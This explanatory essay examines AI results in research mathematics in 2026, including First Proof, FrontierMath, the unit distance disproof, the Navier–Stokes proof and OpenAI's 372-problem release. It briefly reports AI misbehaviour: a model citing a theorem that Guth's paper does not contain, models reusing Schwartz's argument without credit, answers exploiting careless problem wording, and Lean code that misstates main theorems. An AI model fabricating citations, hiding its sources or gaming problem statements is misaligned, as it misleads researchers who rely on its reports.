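In the second round, each contributor had to state in writing beforehand how new the argument was and how hard the problem would be. These estimates were a poor guide to what AI would find hard. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four or five months on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced an essentially flawless proof for $11. Larry Guth had needed about two weeks, working a third of the time, to solve a geometry problem, but no system made substantial progress on it. ChatGPT's attempt cited a theorem from one of Guth's papers that exactly matched the required result, but the paper contains no such theorem.

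Another problem was in tropical geometry. Its contributors gave a sufficiently advanced AI a 40–50% chance of completing the last step of the proof, but all four systems failed.

Richard Schwartz's statement shows why the wording matters. Schwartz had recently settled an old conjecture about how short a paper Möbius band can be, and gave the models a variant. Schwartz expected a good graduate student who knew the earlier solution to manage the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years. A correct proof unlike the original would leave Schwartz "wildly impressed". Three systems solved the problem by adapting Schwartz's published argument, and none properly credited the paper. Without the statement, a reader could easily have thought the models had done years of work in a day.

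Before the June test, the contributors tried their problems on several models, including a weaker version of GPT-5.5, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a search with a model found a paper that nearly answered it. These models had solved none of the ten problems that remained. Because of this screening, the June scores probably understate how often ChatGPT 5.5 Pro would have solved an ordinary research lemma of this length.

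The test also has no fair human score. Nature reported that the models fell short of top mathematicians, but every problem came from people who had already solved it, so the human score was ten out of ten by design. A fair comparison would give all ten problems to mathematicians who had never seen them, with the same 24 hours. Most would presumably struggle outside their own fields.

### Problems rated for importance before anyone solves them

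A lemma with a short proof may be hard without being important. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, which began as a pilot in early 2026, is an attempt to measure importance as well. It uses questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that working mathematicians propose the problems and that an editorial board, which includes Thomas Bloom, reviews them. Each problem goes into one of four tiers:

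| Tier | What a solution would mean |
|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | It would answer a question at least ten years old that at least two independent teams had worked on. |
| Solid Result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical paper answered questions like this. |
| Major Advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take notice. |
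| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know, and it might be among the year's best results. |

Every answer must be something a computer program can check, such as a matrix or a polynomial with special properties. This makes grading easy, but it rules out most of mathematics, where the answer is a general proof. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI may be especially good at the kind of problem that remains. It also guesses that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could accept, so even a perfect model would probably fail at some.

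The first problem solved was a conjecture about hypergraphs, networks in which one link can join more than two points. Will Brian and Paul Larson had published it in 2019 and tried several times to prove it without success. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, the hobbyists who had worked on the Erdős problems, got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Brian had rated the problem "Moderately Interesting" and predicted that a solution would merit publication in a specialist journal.

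After Barreto and Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a FrontierMath problem, Epoch AI repeated the test in its own harness without them. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each solved the problem at least some of the time. This answers much of the objection in a reader's comment on the post, which was that Barreto and Price had hunted for a prompt that worked. The reader compared the result to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people. Because rival companies' models of the same period could also solve the problem, the success is little evidence about GPT-5.4 Pro in particular.

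On July 31, however, Epoch AI removed the problem from the list because, in hindsight, it fell below the minimum standard of importance. Under the published definition, a conjecture from 2019 was too recent even for the lowest tier. In March, Epoch AI had removed another problem after a model produced a solution, saying that no solution would be worth publishing by itself. Both decisions are reasonable, but they weaken the main advantage of a fixed list. If Epoch AI can remove solved problems for being too minor, the remaining ones will make AI look less capable than it is.

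Epoch AI runs each model four times on every problem and retires a problem once somebody solves it, so its tally is a list of solved problems, with no percentage score for each model. The entries also depend on how much credit the AI deserves. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* marks one problem, finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, as provisionally solved by AI. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. An Anthropic researcher credited the result to three people and Claude.

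In August, Epoch AI credited people with solving a second problem, about a polynomial whose roots have a rare kind of symmetry, because the authors said they could not separate their own reasoning from the AI's. A month later, it introduced the label "human + AI" for solutions that people directed but would probably not have reached without AI, and applied it to several problems that had counted as human solutions under the old rule. The number of AI solutions can change a good deal when the labeling rule changes, even if no more problems are solved.

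### Open problems taken from recent papers

Organisers who pick problems by hand may favour ones that suit AI, or ones that don't. One remedy is to use a rule to select problems from published papers. Someone still has to check the answers, though. The papers' authors are well placed to do this, but they may not reply. A made-up example shows how much their silence can matter. Suppose a researcher takes 48 open problems from recent physics papers, and a model produces claimed solutions to 42 of them, or 88%.

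Suppose the researcher then asks 30 groups of authors whether the answers to their problems are right, and 16 groups reply. Three say that the model has solved the problem, nine that it has partly solved it, and four that it is wrong. Three out of 16 is 19%, but nobody knows what the other 14 groups would have said. If none of them would have confirmed a full solution, the true share is 3 out of 30, or 10%. If all of them would have, it is 17 out of 30, or 57%. The same method gives bounds for the other verdicts:

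| Authors' verdict | Share of the 16 replies | Lowest possible share of all 30 | Highest possible share of all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 19% | 10% | 57% |
| Solved or partly solved | 75% | 40% | 87% |
| Wrong | 25% | 13% | 60% |

The true success rate would probably lie well inside these limits, but the replies wouldn't show where. Authors might answer sooner when a solution excites them or when they spot an obvious mistake. Even if the 16 groups were a random sample, three successes would be consistent with true success rates from about 4% to 46%. The firmest conclusion would be that at least 13 of the 30 groups had received a partial or wrong answer, whatever the groups that didn't reply thought. The model's figure of 88% would therefore be no guide to how often it was right.

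In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) chose 200 recent mathematics papers at random and took one conjecture from each. They gave all 200 conjectures to GPT-5.6 Sol, passed those it couldn't settle to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and gave the rest to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Another copy of the same model then reviewed each answer and accepted 84% of them, or about 105 of the 200 conjectures. An attempt typically cost under $2.

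No specialist checked these 105 answers, so they remain candidates. Some seem to exploit careless wording, as many of Aletheia's answers to Erdős problems did. One model refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has only one element and which the authors very likely meant to exclude. A model also judged that about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two stages were "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would routinely try them. Mathematicians might still find it useful to learn, for a dollar, that a conjecture fails as stated.

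### How far the score depends on the list

GPT-6 Astra scored seven out of ten in First Proof, but a pre-release version solved two of the 68 open conjectures (3%) in FrontierMath Erdős, a much harder list. Bloom chose conjectures that seemed especially difficult and interesting, and whose solutions would merit a paper in a leading journal. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

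Part of the gap between 70% and 3% comes from the format. First Proof accepts ordinary written proofs, while FrontierMath Erdős requires a computer-checked proof in Lean, so a model might find a correct argument and run out of money while formalising it. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, the written proof about unit distances took 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to formalise a deep result missing from Lean's library. But most of the gap is probably due to difficulty, since First Proof admits only problems with a known short solution.

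Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures. It solved two of them every time, in six attempts out of six and four out of four, but two others only once in three attempts. Another 172 completed attempts, on 56 other conjectures, all failed. The whole effort cost more than $220,000. Someone who had heard only about the five solutions, one of which settled a question Erdős asked in 1931, could not have guessed how many attempts failed or how much the effort cost.

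A low score on open problems can go out of date quickly. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release, which reported results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math*. Solving a quarter of the list in about three months is strong evidence of rapid progress, because Bloom had picked the problems before anyone solved them. The count doesn't give a success rate for any model, because only Epoch AI had to report failed attempts.

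## The unit distance and Navier–Stokes proofs of 2026

Two of the most famous AI results of 2026 came from outside any fixed test. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. In September, it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. Both proofs are correct, but it is harder to say how much they show about the models, because OpenAI chose the problems, ran the models itself and decided what to disclose.

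### The unit distance conjecture

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of n points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours at distance one and each pair involves two points.

A finer grid can have more pairs of points one unit apart. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* gives the example of a grid with a spacing of one fifth of a unit. Two points are then one unit apart if they are five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps one way and four the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edge has 12 neighbours at distance one. With a spacing of 1/√65 it has 16, since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². By using numbers that are the sum of two squares in more and more ways, Erdős reached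 n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the count grows only slightly faster than n.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More exactly, for any ε above zero, the count stays below n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough. OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), by nine mathematicians who checked the proof, gives a simplified version in which δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. One of the nine, Will Sawin of Princeton, raised δ to 0.014 in separate work. At that rate, the average number of neighbours rises by only about 1% each time the number of points doubles, but the conjecture had ruled out any fixed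 gain. The best proven upper limit is still about n^(4/3), so the true growth rate remains unknown.

Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Number theorists have studied many larger systems of this kind, whose members form a grid in a space of many dimensions. The model projected such grids onto the plane. Sawin explains that mathematicians were unlikely to try this because the natural approach is to take bigger and bigger pieces of one system, which gives the same count as Erdős's whichever system one picks. The model instead kept the size of the piece fixed and moved to systems of higher and higher dimension.

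In simplified form, a piece of dimension f contains about A^f points, and each point has about B^f partners at distance one, where A and B are fixed numbers above 1. If n = A^f, the number of pairs is about

½ × A^f × B^f = ½ × n^(1 + log B / log A)

Since A and B stay the same as f grows, the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. The hard part is showing that suitable systems exist in arbitrarily high dimensions. Number theorists proved most of what this requires decades ago, for other purposes.

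Mathematicians admired the idea. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the leading journals. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly looked for a counterexample of this sort and given up. Thomas Bloom had included the problem in a list of the top ten Erdős problems on April 16, a month before the announcement, so hindsight can't have influenced his judgement of its importance.

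Bloom was less surprised after learning that the model had found a counterexample, and even less so after seeing that it generalised Erdős's grid. According to Bloom, a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, see promise in other number systems and know the relevant number theory. Few people meet all those conditions, and the model had the knowledge and persistence.

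Gowers at first misheard the news, thought the model had proved the conjecture, and spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. He was relieved the next morning to learn that the model had disproved it. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas a computer might conceivably find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

### Erik Hoel's demand for a control

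OpenAI presented the disproof as a sign of what its new model could do. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, the neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel called the result historic but objected that it didn't show the new model was better than earlier ones. He argued that OpenAI needed a control comparison showing that earlier models could not have found the disproof. He listed three other possible explanations for the result: OpenAI might have searched through all the open Erdős problems until the model solved one, this problem might have been "uniquely easy", or OpenAI might have become better at eliciting what its models could already do.

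OpenAI plausibly searched widely for this result, since it wrote that it had tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", without giving the number. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, one of the nine mathematicians, warned that the result does not show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. But OpenAI reran the problem many times with different computing budgets, and according to Understanding AI, its chart shows that the model succeeded in about half of the runs at the largest budget. That rules out a one-in-a-thousand fluke on this problem. The success rate can't be applied to the rest of the collection, because OpenAI measured it on a problem it already knew the model could solve.

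Elicitation can also make a large difference. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google harness in which many copies of a model propose strategies, criticize each other's proposals and combine those that hold up. On 300 research-level theorem-proving tasks, graded automatically, the harness raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 30.3% to 54.0% without changing the model.

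Hoel's most damaging evidence is that a public model could also find the disproof. Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, got it from GPT-5.5 Pro, which anyone could pay to use. Hoel read the transcript and judged that Ma had given the model little help. Ma told it that a disproof was already known, asked for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to develop one. Lin and colleagues later ran their harness on the problem using Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central construction. This is weaker evidence than Ma's because they present the text as a draft rather than a checked proof.

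The disproof therefore gives little reason to think that OpenAI's internal model could do something its predecessors could not. Noam Brown, who leads work on reasoning at OpenAI, responded to Ma's finding by saying that the new model makes such discoveries easier. Suppose, for illustration, that the new model succeeds in 50% of runs and the old one in 2%. The old model would then need about 34 runs to match the new model's chance of success in a single run. If runs cost the same, a company that can check the answers could get the proof from either model, but would pay about 34 times as much with the old one. Such a drop in price is real progress, but detecting it requires many runs of both models without hints, rather than one success.

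Ma's finding also implies that a model already on sale could disprove a famous conjecture, and that nobody had noticed this ability. So although the finding weakens OpenAI's claim about its new model, it strengthens the case that AI in general had become very good at this kind of mathematics earlier than people thought.

Hoel also asked why many more problems weren't being solved if existing models needed only a small hint. Within months, many more were solved. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old statement about networks, in just under an hour with 64 copies working in parallel, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. This was a proof, which Gowers had been relieved not to see in May. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI announced ten more advances on August 1, made by the model it later released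 as GPT-6 Astra. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 mathematics problems.

These later results make it hard to argue that the unit distance problem was a uniquely easy target. They don't show how much of the progress came from better models rather than wider search, since companies were also trying more problems with larger budgets, and few of the announcements included a control. The rising scores in First Proof are better evidence that the models themselves improved.

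### The Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. They treat a fluid as a continuous substance rather than as individual molecules, and engineers and scientists use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. The prize problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so the equations stop describing fluids at a blow-up. Viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid, counteracts blow-up by smoothing out the motion.

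The Clay Institute's formulation contains four statements, A to D, and proving any one settles the problem. A and B say that a fluid with no outside force on it always stays smooth. C and D say that a fluid can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI announced a proof of C and D on September 8, 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

In the solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex. The vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks and speeds up without limit while the total energy stays finite. An infinite force could easily produce infinite speed, so the result is meaningful only if the force stays smooth. The terms for acceleration, pressure and friction therefore have to grow enormously and still cancel so exactly that the remaining force is smooth.

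According to OpenAI, its staff heard a rumour on September 1 that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They decided to try a new internal model, still in training, on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. Copies of the model worked in groups as agents that could run code, read a stored version of the internet and message each other.

Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem in about 50 hours, showing that a fluid without viscosity, which the Euler equations describe, can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. About 10,000 agents completed the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents were launched. Since the Euler solution took about 50 of those hours, the concentrated effort that followed can't have lasted much more than 38. GPT-6 Astra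 needed another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean.

### What the computer check settles

The Lean check establishes that the stated theorem is true. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people still have to make sure it is the right theorem by comparing the formal statement with the question mathematicians had asked. This is far less work than reading the proof, but a small slip in a definition could turn a hard problem into an easy one. A reader of the mathematician Peter Woit's blog also worried that somebody could hide the conclusion among the assumptions of a very long proof. This is easy to check because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on.

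The check can't show how much people helped. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, gave different groups of agents different versions of the statement, moved agents between problems and switched to an improved version of the model partway through. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Dan Roberts of OpenAI compared this sharing to the work of a bumblebee. By OpenAI's account, the insights came from the agents' own results, so the staff acted more like research managers than co-authors. But the group that found the proof had received this guidance, and OpenAI hasn't reported whether any group could have succeeded without it.

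Published figures for the cost differ. OpenAI's executives told reporters that it was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated several million. *A Modest Proposal* (Woit, 2026) puts it at more than $10 million but gives no source, so "several million" is the safer number. The agents working on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which models write. That is about 13 million for each of 10,000 agents, enough for each agent to fill roughly a hundred books.

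OpenAI's figures also partly show how much was attempted. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, so more than half of the output went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the six Millennium problems that were open when the work began, but it cut the other attempts short once Navier–Stokes looked promising, so one in six would be a misleading success rate.

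A verified proof may also teach people very little. Brumfiel's (2026) *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* reported two weeks after the announcement that mathematicians weren't getting much from the solution. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* describes Terence Tao's standard that somebody should be able to give a talk about a proof and answer questions. The unit distance proof met that standard quickly, since nine experts had digested it into a few pages by the day it was announced.

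### Where the idea came from

Much of the strategy for Navier–Stokes came from two Spanish mathematicians, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. While most specialists were using computer simulations to look for a blow-up, the two built one by hand from an infinite series of layers. Tao describes the method as repeatedly adding small, rapidly varying corrections to an existing flow. The flow amplifies each correction exponentially until it dominates, and then the next one is added. By 2023 they had a blow-up for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined layers needed a rough force, and the prize problem requires a smooth one.

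Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, spent a year trying to close that gap with the help of several companies' models. They worked privately, outside their jobs. By August 22 they had a Lean-verified blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They published it on the night of September 7, earlier than planned, because word of their progress had reached OpenAI. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* (Tao 2026) describes the result as a continuation of the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The rumour that OpenAI heard on September 1 was a garbled version of this news. The pair had solved a related problem, and nobody had yet solved any of the remaining Millennium problems.

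Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI's staff answered that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer the question about training. Buckmaster wrote, "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

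In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that the pair's result on the Euler equations with a force came first. It said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before publication, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later it told The New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system. Those two months include August, when the pair verified their Euler proof, but not the earlier part of their year of work.

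Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Euler proof, by Bubeck's account, used an entirely different method from the pair's, while its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one. The similarity is only weak evidence of a leak, because a similar proof was fairly likely even if the model never saw the pair's drafts. Statements C and D are in the official problem, so OpenAI's agents didn't need a tip to consider a smooth force. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had also published their method, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

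Outsiders can't settle the matter without the training data and the prompts. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, summarises a similar complaint that one of OpenAI's ten results from August drew on conversations that Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun, two mathematicians in Dresden, had with ChatGPT. Woit proposes that anyone who publishes a proof found with AI agents should describe exactly how they used them, as experimental scientists describe their apparatus. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted goes further and wants AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

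The dispute matters less for judging the model than it does for the people involved. Even if the model had absorbed every draft, the drafts contained no solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI's agents found one within days. But the more of the strategy the agents inherited, the smaller their own contribution was, and a good part of that strategy was already in the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

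### The November proofs

The September proof left open whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force, as statements A and B ask. On November 20, Tao (2026) announced in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Buckmaster had shown that it can. With Matei Coiculescu, they had also written a human-readable proof for the Euler equations. Tao describes the AI assistance as heavy in both cases. The mathematicians knew the field well, and two of them had spent more than a year on closely related problems. For the Euler equations, they also knew the answer in advance, because OpenAI's agents had found an unforced blow-up in September.

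The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the important zeros of the zeta function, a formula that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, lie on a single line. The generalised version in Tao's title is the same claim about a much larger family of functions. Tao ranked the November results by how well people had "digested" them and put this one last. People set the agenda and supplied the first strategies, so the proof is very strong evidence of what mathematicians and AI can do together, but weaker evidence of what a model would do if simply given the problem.

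### What it is worth to know that a problem can be solved

In several of these cases, the solver had already heard, correctly or not, that somebody else had succeeded. Gowers's rough measure of a proof's difficulty offers a way to estimate how much such news helps. The measure is the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be "look for a counterexample". That hint gave more than one bit of information, the amount needed to choose between two equally likely options, because hardly anyone expected the conjecture to be false.

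Suppose an expert gives the conjecture a 10% chance of being false and therefore spends one day in ten looking for counterexamples. After learning that a counterexample exists, the expert can spend all ten days looking for one. The news increases useful effort tenfold and carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. Wood believes the nine mathematicians would have found a counterexample themselves if somebody had assembled them a month earlier to look for one and they had spent as long on it as they later spent on the model's solution. But without the announcement, nobody had a reason to assemble them.

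This complicates the evidence from Ma and from Lin and colleagues. Both knew that a disproof existed when they chose the problem, and Ma told the model so. Their results show that older models could carry out the argument once someone had pointed them towards it, but not how often those models would have found it on their own. A clean control would be to give the older models OpenAI's original prompt, with no news of the result, and count the successes over many runs.

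A user can easily fake the hint for a model, though, by saying that an open problem has a known solution, as Barreto and Price did when they made Erdős problems sound easier than they were. The user can then ask for a proof in one session and a disproof in another, which at most doubles the compute. OpenAI did something similar with Navier–Stokes when it assigned some groups of agents to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove that they can blow up.

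However, a fake hint can't persuade a company to spend several million dollars. OpenAI spent that much partly because of the rumour of September 1, which was false, and partly because the new model's test scores were rising. Every published solution now gives rival laboratories a better reason to spend heavily on related problems. Some of the rush of results in the autumn of 2026 may therefore have come from laboratories learning which problems to try, as well as from any improvement in the models.

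## OpenAI's release of results on 372 mathematics problems

On October 6, 2026, a month after the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI put 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in a public online repository. They report solutions to 372 open problems, or progress on them, in subjects from geometry to computer science. None is a Millennium Prize Problem. Even so, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich reacted by saying, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). (The Fields Medal is the best-known prize in mathematics.)

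OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it had tried, which it had not done for the unit distance proof. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems.

### What the success rate counts

A score of 372 out of 4,000 is 9.3%. If OpenAI had announced only the most striking results, nobody could have worked out that rate, and even a far weaker model would probably solve at least one problem in 4,000. With this many attempts, chance alone would seldom move the figure by more than a percentage point.

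It matters much more what counts as a success. OpenAI's claim, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) gives it, is that the results "either resolve or make substantial progress on" open problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. They also found that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. The success rate therefore depends on how strict the reader is:

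| What counts as a success | Number of problems | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A solution or progress of any kind | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result that had a complete Lean proof by October 10 | about 156 | 3.9% |

The success rate also depends on which problems OpenAI chose. Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians who responded in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), complained that OpenAI had not explained how it selected them. If it left out problems that looked hopeless, the model would do worse on a list that someone else chose. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement reported a success rate of 45%. The lower rate in October presumably reflects a longer or harder list rather than a weaker model.

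The available evidence suggests that the model did better on the problems mathematicians care about most, contrary to what one would expect. According to Leech and colleagues, the release covers 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as AI models rank them. That is 18%, twice the overall rate. If all 500 were on OpenAI's list, the rate for the other 3,500 was only about 8%. AI rankings are an unreliable measure of importance, and OpenAI may have put extra effort into famous problems. But Xiaolei Wu, who works in group theory, had a similar impression, telling Proofs and Prompts that the list contained almost all the major open problems in the field, though not the Whitehead conjecture. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved in early 2026 had stayed open because they were obscure, and that explanation doesn't fit this release.

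Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. This estimate excludes failed attempts. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, OpenAI spent nearly 11 times that amount per result, or about $1,100 to $11,000. This is still cheap compared with paying a mathematician for several months with no guarantee of a solution.

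### How much outsiders have checked

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By October 10, OpenAI had repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The 17 withdrawn or repaired manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total. The true share with errors is probably higher, since hardly anyone had read most of the papers by then. Wilton thought checking them all would take months.

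Some of the papers build on each other, so an error in one can undermine others. For example, one paper settles whether an algorithm can determine, for every equation of a certain kind, if it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the release. If each of the three papers had an independent 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all three were correct would be 86%.

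Lean proofs reduce this risk. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. None of the three withdrawn papers had any. But in a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, and Xena suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formal proofs were finished.

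Xena also recommends several tests for AI-written Lean code, and noted in mid-November that nobody had yet applied them systematically to this release. The release has encouraged calls to formalise all of mathematics as quickly as possible. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports the goal but warns that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage.

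### The ten results of August

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" by an internal version of Astra, each with a Lean proof, but gave no count of attempts. The ten successes could have come from 20 attempts or from 2,000. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000, or $200 each. This figure apparently leaves out the cost of working on any problems the model failed to solve.

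The batch soon drew complaints about its treatment of earlier work. OpenAI originally said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results relied on recent ideas that OpenAI had not properly credited. One result concerned how tightly equal balls can fit together in spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said its central argument came from a 2016 paper by Miller and a collaborator, and accused OpenAI of "research misconduct".

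The other result was about groups, which are sets of mathematical objects that combine in an organised way. Mathematicians had long wondered whether simpler groups can faithfully approximate every group, in a particular sense. The model found a group that they can't approximate in this way. The proof's key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge was stunned by the announcement but less so after studying the proof.

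OpenAI corrected the wording about the lack of progress. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. Miller believed that the omissions were deliberate, while Fournier-Facio thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit and blamed the company's publicity. Problems with two results out of ten are weak evidence of deliberate misconduct. But the original wording made the results look more impressive than they were, because readers would judge a problem's difficulty by how long experts had been stuck on it.

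The complaints about credit continued in October. Wilton objected to OpenAI's refusal to name authors for the new papers, saying it implied that mathematics was no longer a human activity. OpenAI had argued in August that it would be misleading to claim human authorship of a proof that an AI system had generated entirely.

### A deep result and a more ordinary one

The most celebrated paper in the October release proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The important zeros of the zeta function all lie within a strip one unit wide, and under the Riemann hypothesis they all lie on the line down the middle. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver of the strip that narrows farther along the strip. The 199-page paper rules out zeros in an eighth of the strip on each side.

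This gives a better estimate of how many prime numbers are below a given number x. Leech and colleagues explain that the true count is now known to differ from the predicted one by at most about x^(7/8). If x is 10²⁴, the error is at most roughly 10²¹, whereas the full Riemann hypothesis would lower that limit to roughly 10¹². The mathematician Tim Santens had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction". Frank Calegari, a number theorist, wrote that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

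The ideas in the paper may be less remarkable than the result. The paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The result is also a poor example of what a single prompt can do, because OpenAI acknowledged that it did not come from its standard procedure. The Lean statement of the theorem is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, so it is easy to see that the model proved the right theorem.

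The result was the best of its kind for only 45 days, until the November proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean.

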